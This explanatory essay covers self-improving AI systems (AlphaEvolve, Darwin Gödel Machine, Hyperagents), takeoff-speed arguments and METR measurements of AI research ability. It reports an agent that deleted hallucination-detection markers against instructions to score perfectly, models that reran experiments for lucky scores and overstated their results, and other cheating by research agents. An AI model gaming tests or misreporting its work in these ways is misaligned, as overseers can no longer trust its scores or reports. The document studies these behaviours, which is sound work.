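AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves solutions to a problem rather than the agent that solves it. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system takes a program from its database and shows it to a language model along with other past attempts and their scores. The model proposes edits, the evaluator runs the edited program, and promising versions go back into the database. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally contributes better ideas.

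The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Another discovery sped up the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve uses.

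Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips by May 2026. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. In an electricity grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 to over 88 per cent. The method doesn't depend on Google's own models. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

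People still do much of the work before a run succeeds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator that runs in seconds may therefore have needed a long period of development.

### Hyperagents and other successors

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what an agent should improve, and the agents can't change it. This works for programming because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. It wouldn't work for poetry, since a better poet isn't necessarily better at editing its own code.

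*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does a task and another modifies agents. The second part can rewrite both itself and the first. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM's agents had. The team then ran each version five times on two other tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agent practised by writing rewards for walking forward, but was tested on writing one for raising the robot's body as high as possible.

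| Version | Paper review (median score) | Robot reward (median score) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before evolution | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM after people adapted it to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents that can't change how they improve | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The gain in paper review is smaller than it looks. The original agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right one. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM is also not statistically significant. But the hyperagents reached that level without anyone adapting them, and their robots usually learned to jump, while those of the adapted DGM often only stood tall.

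Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took the modifying part that had evolved on these two tasks, stopped it from changing further, and gave it 50 rounds to produce agents that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the original task-solving part, it raised the score by 0.62. The original modifying part did not improve the score, and transferring only the evolved task-solving part gave 0.10. Among other things, the evolved hyperagents had added a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

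This is good evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement, but the advantage didn't last. When hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tasks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

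Other successors vary the same scheme. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent designs optimizers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a problem, and another rewrites both the first agent's instructions and its own. The optimizers include neural networks that learn, so this system comes closer to Clune's second pillar. It started from a basic template and, after 100 rounds, had produced optimizers that beat recent human designs on three kinds of problem.

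### How much do trained models shorten the route?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of proposals from small language models to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. This is an impressive reduction of about a thousandfold between two versions of one method, though better models aren't the only change. The DGM used even fewer trials, making 80 agents, whereas the Avida populations that could earn energy from all nine logic functions tested about 12 million genotypes each.

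The saving is possible because these mutations, unlike nature's, aren't blind. A language model can read what went wrong, compare earlier attempts and suggest a fix that programmers have used before. Generations are also short. The DGM produced a new agent about every four hours on SWE-bench, and a generation can take only minutes if each test takes seconds.

Byrnes expected people to design the learning algorithm behind general AI, partly because he thought testing each version would take too much computing for an automated search. That reason is now weaker. Novikov and colleagues have only thousands of versions to try, so they find it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each. Byrnes had in mind weeks on a supercomputer, which is far more, so his argument still holds for the largest experiments.

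These savings don't reduce Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations, because that estimate is for a search that begins with the first neurons. The DGM begins with a model that can already read and write code, and evolution contributes only the final improvements. Its success is evidence that selection can quickly improve an already fairly capable system, but not that selection could produce such a system from random bytes.

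Today's self-improving systems fit the engineered route better than the evolved one. They have variation, inheritance and selection, but most of their intelligence comes from a model that people designed and trained. They would move closer to the evolved route if they began to evolve the model as well. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, but left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because training a model takes so much computation. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it uses, which is a small step in that direction. Whether this kind of self-improvement could make progress sudden depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

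Better models may also make some of the evolved software unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models do well on current programming benchmarks with simpler software around them, but they expect external memory, parallel attempts and separate checking to remain useful on harder tasks.

### Where the tests stop helping

Selection can favour better agents only if their test scores differ. A test can be too hard for that, as an IQ test would be for bacteria, but it can also become too easy as agents improve. Under the DGM's formula, an agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks is 73 per cent more likely to become a parent than one that solves 41 per cent and has the same number of children. If the two agents instead solve 99 and 90 per cent, also nine points apart, the better one is only about 1 per cent more likely to become a parent. A different formula could restore some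 of the selection pressure, but no formula can favour better agents once every agent solves every task.

A test based on human judgement may stop being useful earlier. In paper review, the correct answer is whatever the conference decided, so an agent with better judgement than the reviewers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems don't have this limitation, since a computer can check that a new construction is valid and measure how good it is, even if it beats every human result. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program is correct, can also test work that people would struggle to judge. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combined it with teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms. But much of what people mean by general intelligence,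 such as running an organisation or choosing a worthwhile research question, has no such test.

Agents can also raise their scores without doing what the test is meant to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. Their software added markers to the record of each tool use. A checker, whose code the agents couldn't see, looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool it hadn't run. After only two modifications in its line of descent, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results. Another agent made some real progress but scored lower, so selection on the score alone would have favoured the agent that cheated.

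The DGM and Hyperagents papers both suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET did, so that new tasks could replace those that had become too easy. Such a system needs a rule for choosing which new tasks to keep. "Neither too hard nor too easy" was a good enough rule for POET's obstacle courses, but a generator of programming or research tasks could satisfy it forever with puzzles that teach nothing useful. In 2019, Clune called the question of what to reward such a generator for "wide open", and the main Hyperagents experiments of 2026 still used tasks that people had chosen.

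## What could make AI jump suddenly?

AI could jump suddenly if researchers found a single missing idea, if some ability passed a threshold beyond which small gains had much larger effects, or if AI became good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Researchers have measured the third more than the other two, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI already makes researchers at a leading company noticeably faster, but agents working alone still do badly at finding new training methods.

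### One missing idea

If AI lacks only ideas, as McCarthy thought, the last one could act like the single mutation that completed EQU in Avida. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think that one missing piece could cause a sudden jump. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding current systems back. Fixing these faults might suddenly make the systems' other abilities much more useful.

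The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is a less dramatic example. Researchers invented it in 2017, but it took about five years to mature into modern chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that on some graphs the transformer looks like only a modest improvement over rival designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a possible reason why an important idea may take effect slowly. Much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. Such an idea would do little at first and become more valuable as companies bought more chips. If they already had the chips, it could take effect almost at once.

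### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

In a threshold effect, a small change in one quantity causes a large change in the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain of about 100 before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.01, the number of neutrons keeps growing and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 generations. Adding a little more uranium can make this difference, even though each neutron behaves as before.

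Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of a threshold in human evolution too. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but it has much the same parts and no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, yet only humans have reached the moon. Nobody knows exactly what took humans past the threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold.

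Size alone is probably not the explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial figure for GPT-4. That equals five successive fourfold increases. The models improved enormously, but no single increase opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

Many researchers explain humans' lead over chimpanzees mainly by accumulated culture. People with brains like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' history, and none of them could have built a rocket. Since then, each generation has inherited more knowledge, and larger populations have allowed more specialised work. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well using skills learned from their elders. If this explanation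 is right, the gap between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain is much smaller than the moon landing suggests. The human lead is then poor evidence that a slightly better AI would suddenly be far more powerful.

But culture doesn't remove the threshold altogether. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering, so human brains must have gained something that lets them use culture. Knowledge also accumulates only if each generation learns more than it forgets. A slight improvement in memory or teaching could turn steady loss into steady growth, much as a little more uranium does in a reactor. AI may already have passed this threshold, because language models learn from human culture during training. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. How quickly AI can add to that knowledge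 matters more, especially knowledge of how to build better AI.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The idea of explosive feedback goes back to Good, but the modern dispute about it took shape in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated it on a blog. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

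Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve those same tools in private until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He granted that sets of tools often improve one another. But these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

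Hanson's real-world example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood very early what computers could do, but it never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

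Yudkowsky answered that such a team would have more "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better text editor saves a programmer some typing but doesn't speed up the programmer's thinking, whereas an AI that designs a better AI improves the thinking itself. Yudkowsky believed this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't convinced that AI would have a greater cumulative advantage than people with good tools.

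They also disagreed about how far one project could get ahead of the others. Hanson expected a bigger lead where quality depended on a few crucial design choices, and a smaller one where competitors could easily learn what the leader was doing. AI as a whole could therefore advance very fast without any single developer getting far ahead.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case against a sudden jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that many groups want powerful AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that changes it slightly less. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it.

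Christiano also had an answer to the chimpanzee argument. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring large gains in those abilities. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to overlook such easy gains. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises from engineered AI than from evolution. The reason is weaker when an ability has no use until its last part is in place, as with the function EQU in Avida, because developers can't select for the unfinished versions.

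Even a gradual takeoff would bring far faster economic growth than any in history. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In a takeoff that slow, people would get some experience of very powerful AI before the most extreme changes.

### When does feedback accelerate?

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two using a number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. "Software" covers everything in AI except the hardware, including learning algorithms and training data. Its quality has doubled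 when AI systems get as much research done as twice as many copies of the old systems would have done on the same chips.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the amount of computing power is fixed. To double quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling needs the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last one. But the researchers are now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

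2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

With *r* = 2, the times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same condition: with full automation and fixed computing power, growth becomes infinite in finite time only if *r* is greater than 1. This is also a threshold effect, since a small change in *r* near 1 determines whether progress slows down or speeds up.

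Nothing in the real world can double infinitely many times. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so some best program must exist, and *r* has to fall as AI approaches it. Other limits would come sooner. In the example with *r* = 2, the eleventh doubling would take 11 days and the twenty-first less than nine hours, but training a new system can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner can't use the same gain to train a larger system.

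Progress can also be fast without accelerating. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but quality would rise about thirtyfold in the first year. If *r* were 3 instead, the next four doublings would take roughly 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Estimates of *r*

No one can measure *r* under full automation yet, so researchers estimate it from human work. They compare how quickly algorithms became more efficient with how quickly the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

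| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, and at 2.4, about a third less time. Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some improvements made after training and some new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. Allowing for both, they put *r* at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

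The main weakness of the estimates is that computing power was growing throughout the period they cover. More chips allow more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers without adding any chips raised research output by only 41 per cent, a factor of √2. Each doubling of quality would then take 2^(1/*r* − 0.5) times as long as the last, and feedback would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2, which is higher than most of the estimates in the table.

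It therefore matters a lot whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with data from leading AI companies. Its baseline estimate is that researchers and computing power can largely replace each other. When it also accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI systems, it finds that researchers and computing power can't replace each other. In that case, a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration however many AI researchers there were. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Epoch AI suggests that some ideas prove their worth only at large scale. If so, small experiments would be less informative.

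### Unused computing power

Any of these jumps would be larger if plenty of computing power were available when it began. Chips already running a wasteful algorithm would count too, because a better algorithm could do more with them. Training GPT-6 Astra took as much computation as the brains of about 16,000 people perform while growing up, by Moravec's estimate for the brain, or nearly a thousand by the higher estimate that Eth and Davidson use. If somebody discovered how to learn as efficiently as people do, the hardware for that one training run could train about a thousand such systems, or perhaps one far more capable system.

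If the jump came from a missing idea, this reserve of computing power would determine how much the idea could achieve before anyone built another data centre. A delay in finding the idea could make the jump bigger, because training runs that kept growing fivefold a year would be 125 times as large after three years. If the jump came from crossing a threshold, the developer could immediately run many copies of the new system. The Colossus 2 data centre could in theory support about three million human-equivalent minds, assuming 10^15 operations per second for each brain, although memory and communication between chips would probably reduce that number.

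Feedback could draw on the reserve repeatedly, since each gain in efficiency would free chips for more AI researchers or experiments without anyone having to wait for a new factory. All three jumps would be smaller if developers were already using their chips almost as well as possible, but the comparison with human learning suggests that they are still far from that point.

### How much AI research can AI do?

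AI already does much of the programming at AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. This figure is weak evidence about the pace of research, since writing code may not have been what slowed the researchers down.

Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including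 other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If both central figures are right, AI assistance was increasing the pace by about 80 per cent of its earlier level.

This looks more like Christiano's gradual feedback than a sudden jump, since AI was having a substantial effect before it could do the whole job. But it may not stay gradual. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That extrapolation is fragile because speeding up human researchers is a different task from replacing them. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid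 helping other developers. This secrecy blocks the flow of information that Hanson expected to keep competitors close together.

AI agents have been less impressive when tested alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. Human researchers had recently published a good one that neither model had seen. After adjustment for the extra time it needed, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gains, while Fable 5's achieved no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models still couldn't fully match the published method, even though they apparently knew it.

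A broader test, RSI Bench, has 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, including choosing training data and designing model architectures. Yi and Gosai (2026) explain in *Introducing RSI Bench* that an agent starts each task with a working solution and is scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4. On tasks that concern the main stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. These scores don't measure how much of a researcher's job AI can do. A perfect result, such as zero error, may be impossible for anyone to reach, so scores from human experts would make the models' scores easier to interpret.

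Agents do much better when they can test many ideas with little computing power and against a clear score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked teams of five agents to correct faults in small language models. The ten faults included deception, flattery of users and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and posted the result for the others. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

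Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because their winning idea was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The result is still strong evidence that automated trial and error can be very productive, especially as an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results.

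Another experiment comes closer to the feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore help improve a stronger one, but here it improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its ability to do research.

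Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when faults appear only in tasks that take days, because each trial will then take much longer. Some research also lacks a reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research of this kind could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Even with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier result, as Sol and Fable 5 had done. If an AI research programme rewarded this habit, its reported progress could accelerate without any real improvement.

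### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could carry AI far beyond human intelligence in a short time. His first argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence, because many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off. In a famous model from 1960, for example, the world's population became infinite by 2026. This is a good argument against confidence in an unlimited explosion. It is much weaker against the less extreme claim that AI might compress several years of progress into one, which could still take people by surprise.

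Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort roughly eighteenfold. Advocates of an explosion can accept this, and Thorstad notes that some do, because *r* already takes it into account. His own example shows why the objection isn't decisive. Over those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings of capacity, which is an *r* of about 5. But the example doesn't show that *r* for AI software will stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

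His third and fourth objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Chips also need energy, materials and factories, and their smallest parts are already approaching the size of atoms. These limits make infinite growth impossible, but they may leave room for a large jump. A tenfold speedup would fit ten years of research into one. A software explosion wouldn't need better chips, though it might need more of them for experiments.

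Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Eth and Davidson avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by measuring software quality by how much research the software produces. That is the right quantity for studying feedback, but it is hard to measure while people still do part of the research.

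### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on bottlenecks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless institutions find better ways to run them.

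This argument is persuasive about AI's effects on society, but it applies less well to AI's abilities. A company that uses AI to develop its next model doesn't have to run clinical trials or persuade thousands of other organisations to change how they work. Its system could improve suddenly in the laboratory while hospitals and offices carried on much as before.

Kapoor and colleagues have a second argument that does bear on a jump in ability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If such research is essential to progress, rapid gains on benchmarks may be poor evidence of how close AI is to improving itself.

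Much AI research, however, has a measurable aim, such as making training faster or reducing a model's errors. Chen's agents made progress on measurable aims without human guidance, and automating that work alone might speed up the field considerably. How far automation could go depends on whether agents that achieve better scores eventually get better at judging which experiments are worth running. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing. A sharp rise in open-ended research ability would be much stronger evidence that feedback is approaching than another high score on tasks that a computer can check.

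## Has AI progress so far been steady or sudden?

On broad measures, AI's abilities have grown fairly steadily since 2019, and faster since about 2024, while scores on some individual tests have risen sharply within months. The same systems can seem to improve smoothly or abruptly, depending on what people measure and how they score it. This record covers only one way of making AI, so it is much more relevant to the engineered route than to the evolved one.

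### How many years of progress arrived at once?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If the longest bridge span has been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge adds 500 metres, that is a jump of 50 years. If a quantity usually doubles every five years, a sudden eightfold rise is a jump of 15 years.

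*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that each added between ten and a hundred years. The ten include the first atomic bombs, judged by explosive power per kilogram, and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, judged by how quickly a short message could cross.

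Large jumps are rarer than these numbers suggest, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. Their count gives only a loose upper bound for similar technologies (AI Impacts, 2015). Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The group knew of no compelling reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it called the question open. It last updated that judgement in May 2020, before most of the progress that people now argue about.

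### When small gains transform a score

Scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an AI system has to get all 20 steps of a task right to finish it. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent.

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 20 | Chance of finishing all 20 | Longest task it finishes at least half the time |
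|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 6 steps |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 98% | 692 steps |

Between the second and third rows, the improvement is small if measured by correct steps but large if measured by finished tasks, because the system goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. The example assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. If a system with 90 per cent accuracy could notice and repair half its mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 95 per cent and its chance of finishing would triple to 36 per cent.

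Arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP or more. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

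Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that harsh scoring had created many of these jumps. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made abilities "emerge" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsher score.

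Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when performance was scored on a smoother scale. But such jumps may be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to forecast when the ability would appear without that training. In some cases, the forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

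The 2023 reply is convincing about many of the original graphs, but a jump on one score can still matter when another score shows smooth progress. A program that is correct except for one line may not run at all, so where only a finished result is useful or dangerous, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. A smoother score can show an ability approaching, but only if somebody has thought to measure it beforehand.

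### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures AI progress using tasks of very different lengths, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It records how long skilled people take to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people five hours, which agents usually finish much faster.

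The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
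| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

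A doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, is faster than the early trend. In January, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for the period since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days for the period since 2024 (about 17-fold). There is no sign in these figures that the trend sped up again during 2026.

Part of the measured acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for largely the same models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from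 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, released in 2024, at about 6 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since then took place in the range where growth is easier, but the rise from one hour to a work week did not.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

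A steady trend can still surprise people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the upper end of her range more than a month before the year ended. She had expected exponential growth, but even a modest error in the doubling time soon makes a forecast badly wrong.

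### Work that a computer can't check

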